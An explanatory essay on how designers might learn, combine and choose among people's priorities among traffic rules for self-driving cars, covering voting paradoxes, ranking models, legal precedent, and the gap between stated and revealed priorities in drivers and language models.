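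The 147 people whose answers and models were steadiest came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a designer should trust their later answers, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

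Averages over many people can hide inconsistencies in individual choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices with the values they put on the same options. Group averages look largely consistent with stable preferences plus noise, but the choices often look inconsistent with stable preferences once the analysis accounts for each person's stated values. The form of the noise is also uncertain. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) points out that different assumptions about errors can generate the same choice probabilities.

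### Priorities that change with the context

Norm A protects the cyclist, B forbids crossing the line and C forbids holding up traffic. If the driver does cross on straight roads and wait at blind bends, an observer can assign her two priority orders: A, C, B for straight roads and A, B, C for bends. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a planner that works with such orders. Its example car puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in crowded streets. The contexts are also ranked, so when a road belongs to two of them, the planner uses the order of the higher-ranked one.

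The planner works out the best policy for each context as if that context covered the whole world, then uses each policy only in the states that belong to its context. The combined policy can send an agent in circles. For example, a taxi might leave a rough road because comfort comes first there, then turn back because the next road has a different order of priorities. The planner therefore looks for states from which the agent can never reach its goal, and recalculates the policies of the lower-ranked contexts until no such states remain.

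Rustagi and colleagues' method can also infer which context each state belongs to. For every state in an expert's demonstrations, it checks which contexts' policies would have chosen the expert's action. It combines these matches with the rewards expected in each context and picks the most probable context, breaking ties in favor of the higher-ranked one. For states the expert never visited, it relies on the policies and rewards alone.

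With the correct contexts, the agent always reached its goal in three simulated worlds. With contexts inferred from 10 demonstrations, it succeeded in 97.2% of trials with an underwater robot, 96.4% in a warehouse and 62.8% with a taxi. The method takes the list of contexts and the order for each one as given, and the expert was a simulation that followed them exactly. An observer of real drivers would have to learn the orders too.

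An apparent second order may instead be a sign of a missing rule. Suppose the observer adds a rule D against entering the oncoming lane without a clear view. Under the single order A, D, C, B, the driver crosses on a straight road and waits at a bend, just as she does under the two orders. The observer can tell the two explanations apart at a bend where she could pass by crossing a solid line on her other side into an empty bus lane, which would break B but not D. Under the two orders she waits, because B outranks C at bends, while under the single order she uses the bus lane.

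### Three drivers and a circle

Several people can contradict one another even if each is perfectly consistent. Suppose three drivers rank the same three rules:

- Driver 1: A, B, C
- Driver 2: B, C, A
- Driver 3: C, A, B

Drivers 1 and 3 rank A above B, drivers 1 and 2 rank B above C, and drivers 2 and 3 rank C above A, so the majority's priorities form a cycle. On the van street, two of the three drivers prefer crossing the line to squeezing past the cyclist, two prefer waiting to crossing, and two prefer squeezing past to waiting. Whichever of these a self-driving car does, a majority would prefer one of the others.

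Three drivers can rank three rules in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a circle of majority preferences. If three drivers ranked fourteen rules at random, about 20 of the 364 sets of three rules would produce circles on average. Real drivers agree much more than that, and even limited agreement can rule out a circle. For example, no circle is possible if nobody ranks the cyclist rule last of the three. A circle in either direction would need one majority that ranks the cyclist rule below a second rule and another that ranks the second rule below the third. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that person would have to rank the cyclist rule last.

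In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Take at least two people and at least three rules, and suppose that people may hold any orders at all. No procedure for turning their orders into one group order can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one rule above another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two rules depends only on how each person ranks those two.
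- No single person's order always prevails.

Anyone who wants a single complete ranking for a car must therefore give up one of the conditions or assume that people's rankings are alike in some way.

### Averaging weights

Weights seem to make it possible to combine contradictory choices, because they express how much more one rule matters than another. An analyst could infer each person's weights and average them. If one driver gives rules A and B weights of 10 and 1, and another gives them weights of 1 and 2, the averages are 5.5 and 1.5, which favors A.

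Multiplying the second driver's weights by ten, to 10 and 20, changes none of her choices, but the averages become 10 and 10.5, which favors B. The analyst cannot tell from her choices which version of her weights to use, so the average has no fixed meaning.

The usual remedy is to scale each person's weights so that they add up to 1. The first driver's weights for A and B become 0.91 and 0.09, the second driver's become 0.33 and 0.67, and the averages are 0.62 and 0.38. This favors A again, but the result now depends on units. If both violations were measured in meters and the analyst switches to centimeters for the distance over the line, each driver's weight for B falls to a hundredth of what it was. After rescaling and averaging, a meter over the line counts as slightly worse than a meter of missing clearance, which favors B.

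Taking the geometric mean of the ratios avoids both problems. The first driver weighs A against B at 10 to 1 and the second at 1 to 2, and the geometric mean of 10 and 0.5 is about 2.24, whatever the scale or units. However, people with extreme ratios have great influence on the result. If the first driver's ratio were a million, the mean would be about 707. Choices often put no upper limit on a ratio, so the group's priorities could depend on an arbitrary number that the learning algorithm returned for one person.

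Weights are also comparable only if people mean the same thing by each rule. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore fixes what each value means in practice before learning how much each agent cares about it. For example, drivers would have to agree on how much room a cyclist needs before anyone compared their weights for the cyclist rule.

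### The order with the fewest disagreements

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, keeps a single order and gives up Arrow's second condition. It counts, for each possible order, how many times a person ranks a pair of rules the other way, and chooses the order with the lowest total. Suppose nine drivers hold these orders:

| Number of drivers | Order |
|---|---|
| 4 | B, C, A |
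| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, A, B |

The majorities again form a cycle: 5 to 4 for A over B, 7 to 2 for B over C, and 6 to 3 for C over A. The order B, C, A has 10 disagreements, and the next best, A, B, C, has 12. Kemeny's rule therefore gives B, C, A, which goes against only the narrowest majority, the one for A over B.

Now suppose that every driver moves C to the bottom, and nobody changes their mind about A and B. The circle disappears, and the rule ranks A above B. Whether the rule ranks the line above the cyclist therefore depends on the drivers' views about holding up traffic. A designer may find that hard to defend to a cyclist, but every procedure that keeps Arrow's other two conditions will sometimes behave this way.

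Kemeny's rule can also end in a tie, as it does for the three drivers at the start of this discussion. Each driver's own order has four disagreements, and the other three possible orders have five each. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, but for 14 rules a program can find it by working through sets of rules, as it can with one driver's choices.

The rule has a statistical justification if everyone's order is an imperfect copy of one underlying order. In the model that Colin Mallows published in 1957, the probability that a person holds the order $\pi$ is

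$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\sigma)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the central order, $d$ is the number of pairs that the two orders rank differently, and $\theta$ measures how closely people keep to the center. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The central order that makes the data most probable is the one that Kemeny's rule picks.

The nine drivers do not fit this model well. Four have the order B, C, A, and each of the other five differs from it on two pairs. None differs on just one pair, although the model makes any order that differs on one pair more probable than any order that differs on more. Nine drivers are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests separate groups with different priorities.

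### Finding groups

A mixture model allows for such groups. It gives each group $k$ its own central order $\sigma_k$, its own $\theta_k$ and a share $p_k$ of the population:

$$P(\pi) = \sum_k p_k\, \frac{e^{-\theta_k\, d(\pi,\sigma_k)}}{Z(\theta_k)}$$

A standard algorithm starts with a guess at the groups, estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, recalculates each group's central order and share of people, and repeats. Adding a group never worsens the fit and can improve it until every distinct order has its own group, so the analyst has to penalize extra groups or test the model on new people.

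When annotators split evenly over a driving clip, they may all be unsure, or they may form two groups, each certain of a different answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives each clip a single score, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because only the unsure annotators would switch sides.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) groups people by weights instead of orders. It defines a society's value system as a shared understanding of what each value means, plus a set of weights for each group. People compare pairs of options on each value and overall. The method then groups people by how well a set of weights reproduces their comparisons, which avoids averaging weights whose scale is arbitrary.

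The method balances two goals, representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the share of each person's comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over people. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly the same. The 2025 study used real choices between train routes and examined whether the groups matched purposes such as shopping or business. If they do, the same traveler could belong to different groups on different trips, and some apparent disagreement between people would come from leaving out the purpose of the trip.

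The follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to behavior over time. In one simulation, 15 firefighters had five sets of weights among them for professional practice and saving lives at all costs. The method found four groups in eight of ten runs and all five in the other two. The groups' weights matched 96.8% of comparisons that the method had not trained on. In a simulated driving world, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights among them for reaching the destination, respecting pedestrians and comfort. The method found four to six groups, whose weights matched 90.8% of such comparisons.

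These groups are convenient summaries more than distinct camps. In both worlds, the two most similar groups disagreed on fewer than 5% of comparisons. The score that balances the two goals also does little to discourage such near-duplicates:

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

A lower score is better, and raising conciseness from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers it by only about 9%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose this form for the score to prioritize representativeness.

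Unlike a single priority order, a mixture of orders represents minority priorities. But it gives a designer no way to choose among the orders when people from different groups share a road.

### What everyone can accept

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, ask for less than a complete order. Each person makes statements such as "I prefer this option to that one", and the method looks for a set of statements that could serve as common ground. A middle ground has to meet five conditions:

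- Its statements fit together and rule something out.
- If everyone's statements are compatible, it is equivalent to all of them combined.
- Each of its statements is compatible with every single statement that anyone made.
- Each of its statements follows from what at least one person said.
- It is as strong as the other four conditions allow.

Suppose two drivers disagree about whether rule A or rule B matters more, and say nothing else. If their priorities are strict orders that may leave out rules they don't care about, their middle ground is only that both rules matter. Each driver's statement implies that one of the rules matters, and the other driver can accept that. This agreement doesn't determine which rule a car should break, and George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision.

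Sometimes no compromise is possible. If one person says that keeping A alone is as good as keeping both rules, and another says the same about B, each considers the other's rule worthless. Neither can accept anything informative that follows from the other's view.

There can also be more than one middle ground. Suppose driver 1 ranks A above B and C above D, where D is now the speed limit, and driver 2 ranks both pairs the other way. A car must break either A and C or B and D. Driver 1's statements imply that it should break B and D, and driver 2's imply the opposite. Each conclusion is compatible with any single statement by either driver. If driver 2 says only that B outranks A, for example, the order C, B, A, D, from highest to lowest, is consistent with her statement and still favors breaking B and D. One middle ground therefore includes driver 1's conclusion and another includes driver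 2's. Neither seems to be much of a middle ground on this conflict, because each adopts one driver's conclusion in full.

The computing time depends on the kind of priorities. For strict orders, a program can quickly decide whether a middle ground exists by testing two statements per rule, or 28 for 14 rules. The known algorithm for constructing one takes much longer, because it goes through about $2^{27}$ (134 million) statements for 14 yes-or-no rules. If people may also add up several rules at one level of the order, even deciding whether a set of preferences is consistent is NP-complete, and George and Ozaki show that this is true even for sets of three statements.

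### Priorities from precedent

Courts combine the priorities of many judges one case at a time. In the philosopher John Horty's "reason model" of precedent, a case consists of the facts, the outcome and the reason the court gave. Each fact favors one side. When the court decides for one side, it gives its reason priority over everything that favored the other side in that case. Later courts may add priorities but must not contradict the existing ones.

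Suppose a court rules that a driver was right to cross a solid line because there was a cyclist in her lane. The cyclist's presence now outweighs the rule against crossing the line. A later court can still rule against a driver who crossed for a cyclist at a blind bend, as long as it gives the bend as its reason, because the first case involved no bend. But if the facts are the same as in the first case, the court has to allow the crossing.

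This procedure needs no vote and no comparison of weights, but it doesn't give everyone an equal say, because the first judge to hear a conflict settles it for later judges. If two judges disagree about cyclists and solid lines, the resulting law depends on whose case came first.

The model assumes that the existing cases are consistent, but real cases often are not. If existing cases already contradict one another, no new decision can make the whole set consistent, so taken literally the model would rule out every decision. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that courts should instead add no new contradictions.

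One of her examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change their tax residence. Mr. A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only a month there, and the court refused his request because of the short stay. Mrs. B had also spent only a month abroad, where she had a job and a bank account, and the court granted her request because of the job. The two rulings contradict each other on whether a job outweighs a short stay.

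Mr. C has a job abroad, has spent a month there, and still owns a house in his home country. The court must refuse his request, because granting it would mean ruling that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together. That ruling would contradict the one on Mr. A in a new way, and Mrs. B's case does not support it, because she owned no house at home.

Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, however inconsistent the earlier cases are. A court can also check a decision by comparing it with each earlier case, instead of with every possible combination of facts. If the rules permit a decision for either side, she suggests preferring the one that fewer precedents contradict, provided that at least as many precedents support it as support the other. This is again a kind of vote, but it counts precedents instead of people. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) uses the hierarchy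 of courts and the order in which cases were decided, so that overruled decisions no longer bind anyone.

Precedents may still not give a planner the order it needs. Suppose four courts rule that a cyclist outweighs a solid line, the line outweighs a queue of traffic, the queue outweighs a blind bend, and the bend outweighs a cyclist. These rulings are consistent by the definitions Canavotto uses, because no two of them directly contradict each other. But they form a cycle, so no strict order of the four reasons fits them all.

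## Priorities people act on and priorities they endorse

A driver can be consistent and still wish she drove differently. Her revealed priorities are the ones that fit what she does, which may differ from the endorsed priorities she stands by on reflection. Methods that learn from driving recover the revealed priorities, and a designer has to decide whether a car should copy them.

### Copying drivers who speed

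*Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of British car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did so on motorways. FOX 32 Chicago's *State-by-state ranking* (2026) reports that more than three quarters of American drivers speed at least occasionally. Suppose an algorithm has one rule against speeding and another for making progress. If it learns how to rank them from a road where most drivers speed, it will put progress first, and a car that uses this ranking will speed too.

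Drivers who speed have two fairly good defenses. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 US drivers for *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), and 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. If they are right, speeding in fast traffic protects people. Drivers also generally considered the limits appropriate, but many accepted driving about 10 mph over them. Their norm may be "no more than 10 over", in which case the analyst has written down the wrong rule.

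Neither defense supports the order the algorithm learned. The first justifies only an exception for fast traffic, and the second justifies only a limit 10 mph higher. A car that ranks progress above the limit would also speed on an empty road, by as much as its safety rules allowed.

The main reason to refuse is the harm speeding causes. Speeding was a factor in nearly 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024, according to federal figures cited in Puma's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*. Pedestrians and other drivers bear part of that risk without having chosen it.

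The learned order would also depend on how police enforce the speed limit. Drivers in the survey typically expected enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit, and 79% named avoiding a ticket as a reason to slow down, while 72% named avoiding a crash. The weight an algorithm infers for the speed limit therefore partly reflects the effect of fines and patrols. Removing a city's speed cameras would probably lower that weight even if nobody changed their mind about speeding.

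Copying drivers' speeds could also reinforce them, because drivers set their speed partly by the cars around them, and a fleet that copied them would be among those cars. Graham, in *AAA: Is raising the speed limit worth it?*, reports that when officials raise limits to match actual speeds, people still go faster. The evidence on crashes is thinner. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *First do no harm* describes a study of 12 roads, six of them with raised limits. Higher limits were associated with more crashes on two interstates, but results varied across the sites.

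### Do drivers disapprove of what they do?

Many drivers who speed may not be hypocrites. In a survey reported by Claims Journal (2015), 44% of drivers had recently gone at least 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, and 65% called doing so completely unacceptable. But the 35% who did not call it completely unacceptable could include most of the 44% who did it, so perhaps only 9% of drivers did something they condemned.

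That explanation works less well for texting while driving. AAA (2025) found that 94% of drivers considered texting or emailing at the wheel extremely or very dangerous, and 28% had texted while driving. Since at most 6% of drivers could have texted without considering it that dangerous, at least 22%, or nearly four in five of those who texted, did so despite considering it that dangerous.

Weakness and habit explain texting better than they explain speeding, which many drivers defend. Steinbach and colleagues sorted drivers into five groups. Two groups (21% and 14% of drivers) favor obeying the limit, and a third (26%) generally obeys it but wants experienced drivers to have some discretion. The remaining 39% either see speeding as routine or think the driver should decide how fast to go.

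Some of that approval may come after the behavior. Drivers justified speeding by playing down its consequences or blaming the traffic, which psychologists call moral disengagement. If a driver speeds out of habit and then finds a reason for it, her stated priorities will match her conduct, and comparing the two will not reveal the habit.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

People can also endorse one order of priorities for everybody and want another for themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about self-driving cars that must kill either pedestrians or their own passengers. In the first, with 182 people, 76% said sacrificing one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Three later surveys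 asked about buying a car programmed to minimize deaths. The table gives median answers on scales that run up to 100.

| People surveyed | Question | Answer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 | How likely are you to buy one, if it might sacrifice you and a family member? | 19 | 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give it as a car to buy? | 33 | 50 for its morality, and 50 as a car for others |
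| 393 | How likely are you to buy one if the government requires this programming? | 21 | 59 without the regulation |

An algorithm that learned from the moral ratings would prioritize minimizing deaths, while one that learned from the buying answers would prioritize protecting passengers. Nobody actually bought a car, so both sets of answers record only what people said.

Endorsing one priority and acting on another can be consistent. Someone might want every car to minimize deaths but be unwilling to buy such a car before others do, much as people support a tax without volunteering to pay it alone. Such a person should welcome a law, but in a survey of 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice of passengers stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when a car could save ten lives.

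Steinbach and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with devices that warn drivers about speeding or stop them from doing it. Between nearly a quarter and more than half of drivers would accept a device in their own car, depending on how restrictive it was. They were more willing to see them in the cars of certain groups, including young drivers, old drivers and proven offenders.

People may also hold automated cars to a different standard from human drivers. In the survey of 376 people, participants rated self-sacrifice as about equally moral for a human driver and for an algorithm, but were more willing to have the law enforce it on algorithms. Peng Liu and colleagues found in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. So a driver who endorses her own speeding might still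 object to a car that copies it.

### The Moral Machine and virtual driving

The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should kill. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest tendencies were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

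Critics doubt that these answers show what people endorse. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men. They also had to pick one side. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that a car should treat the two sides equally, most did so for features such as gender and social status. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who holds several strong priorities and find that forced choices can distort what that person reports. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) adds that such surveys may not adequately reflect real situations.

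Virtual reality brings people a little closer to real action. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put participants in a virtual car that was about to hit someone. Participants generally spared the larger number of people, and other features of the scene, such as whether the victims stood on a sidewalk, had limited influence.

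That agrees with what most people say about saving more lives, but the two methods do not always give the same result. Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) compared written answers with virtual action in a dilemma where pushing one person to his death saves several others. People were more willing to push in virtual reality than to approve of pushing on paper, so losing their nerve when they had to act would not explain the difference. The study doesn't show which answer they would defend afterwards, and people may find it easier to push a virtual victim.

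### Stated and revealed rankings in language models

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with language models. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more, drawing on 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness. They then ranked the values by each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Privacy ranked 14th in both models' stated priorities but first in their choices.

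The gap between the priorities a model endorses and those it acts on depends heavily on the format of the questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". When only the questions about values allowed these answers, the correlation between endorsed and acted-on priorities rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one Llama model. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, because the models declined to choose so often that few choices were left to rank their priorities by.

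People's choices don't match their stated values much better than language models' do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a values questionnaire with choices in everyday scenarios, and found an average correlation of 0.41 for 47 people and 0.32 for ten language models. Some of the mismatch in people is noise, since they gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69% of the time.

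In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much weight they gave to different errors in medical diagnosis. The stated weights matched 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, while weights inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%. The inferred weights had an advantage, because the researchers seem to have tested them on the same decisions used to fit them. For Llama 4 Scout, the best stated weights matched 60.4% of decisions and the inferred weights matched 61.3%.

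Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a choice in a hypothetical dilemma is not a revealed preference because it has no consequences, so they had each of 20 models perform the tasks it chose.

### Which priorities should count?

One view is that behavior is the best evidence of people's priorities because people can state priorities without acting on them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well choices and written instructions predicted the later choices of 267 people. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. An agent given only the past choices predicted 74% of the person's later choices, and one given only the instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as accurately as one given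 the instructions.

People in this experiment could earn money by writing good instructions, but they found their preferences hard to put into words. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, its instructions predicted about as well as the choices did.

The test also favors behavior, because it scores both agents on how well they predict more behavior. A driver who texts every day and wishes she didn't will probably text tomorrow. Her past texting predicts this better than her regret does, but it is no evidence that she wants a car to put messages ahead of safety.

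Her regret is the reason to give reflection more authority than conduct. But people's answers on reflection depend on what they are asked. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants favored one car when asked which was moral and another when asked which they would buy, and many people stop choosing between lives when they can ask for equal treatment. People can also be wrong about themselves. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes people who saw the values that a language model had inferred from their casual conversations. One conceded that the model had sometimes captured his actual stance better than his own answers did.

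Broad values are also a poor guide to particular conflicts. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) asked 396 people which of two conflicting rules about sharing a family member's location they would keep. Knowing how a person ranked values such as privacy and safety improved predictions, but less than knowing which rule was newer, and which was an obligation and which a prohibition. A designer who wants to know whether a driver endorses crossing the solid line should therefore ask her about the street with the van, and include the cyclist and the queue of traffic in the question.

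According to a third view, how people act and what they endorse on reflection are not enough to decide what a public rule should be. The driver's priorities affect the cyclist, who had no part in forming them. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age or gender in unavoidable accidents, although visitors to the Moral Machine website preferred to spare the young. A majority preference does not by itself make such a distinction fair to the people it puts at risk.

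But a rule that ignores what people do and accept can fail at its purpose. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring self-driving cars to minimize deaths could discourage buyers, and that the delay in adopting these safer cars could cause more deaths than the rule would prevent. Regulators therefore need data on conduct to predict what a rule will achieve, even if the data cannot determine what the rule should be. For choices that affect only the people in the car, such as how to balance a smooth ride against a faster one, the owner's priorities seem a good enough basis for deciding.

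### Fixing some priorities and learning the rest

The simplest compromise is to fix the top priorities by hand and learn the others. Censi and colleagues would protect safety rules this way. The risk of learning those rules' priority is clear from the models that preferred hitting a pedestrian to hitting a vehicle after training on the crowd's judgments. Weighted STL has a related safeguard in its built-in preference for lawful drives.

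The designer still has to decide which rules to fix and which to learn. The expert rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested lists the speed limit 13th of 14 rules. It has no rule about progress, so it doesn't favor speeding to save time. If a designer fixed only the collision rules, added a progress rule and learned the rest from traffic, the car would learn to speed as other drivers do.

Moving the whole speed limit to the top of the ranking would cause a different problem, because the car could no longer exceed it briefly to give a cyclist more room. A better option is to split the rule. The designer could rank "never more than 10 mph over" near the top by hand and use the data to determine how much smaller excesses matter. Someone would still have to choose the 10 mph threshold and take responsibility for it.

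### Letting people amend the order

A designer could also show people the order of priorities that an algorithm learned from them and let them change it. This would catch some mistakes. One participant in *AI and My Values* objected that the model had inferred too much from a remark about a cheap kebab.

However, people may be poor judges of a priority order as a whole. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an agent based on their choices or one based on their instructions should act for them. Participants picked the better agent about as often as chance would predict. Drivers would probably do better comparing clips of what the car would do before and after a change than editing a list of rules or weights.

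Drivers also need a way to say they are undecided. Flanigan and Si find that allowing this answer can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences accurately. If a driver can't decide between the cyclist and the queue of traffic, the designer can use a public rule for that pair instead of recording a guess.

### Asking for reasons

The last compromise is to collect people's reasons along with their choices, as Keswani and colleagues recommend for people whose answers change over time. Reasons can distinguish motives that look the same on a recording. In the 2026 survey, 31% of drivers said they sped to get around slower drivers, 25% to arrive sooner and 21% to avoid holding up traffic. An algorithm with a single progress rule would treat all three as the same priority, although the third shows concern for other people.

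Stated reasons can be wrong too. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options and name the factor that mattered most. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but its estimate of the decisive factor matched the language model's stated factor only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, which only estimates what drove each choice.

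An analyst can check many of the reasons drivers give against their further behavior. A driver who says she speeds to avoid holding up traffic should slow down when nobody is behind her. If she doesn't, the analyst should not give her car a rule about courtesy based on her explanation.
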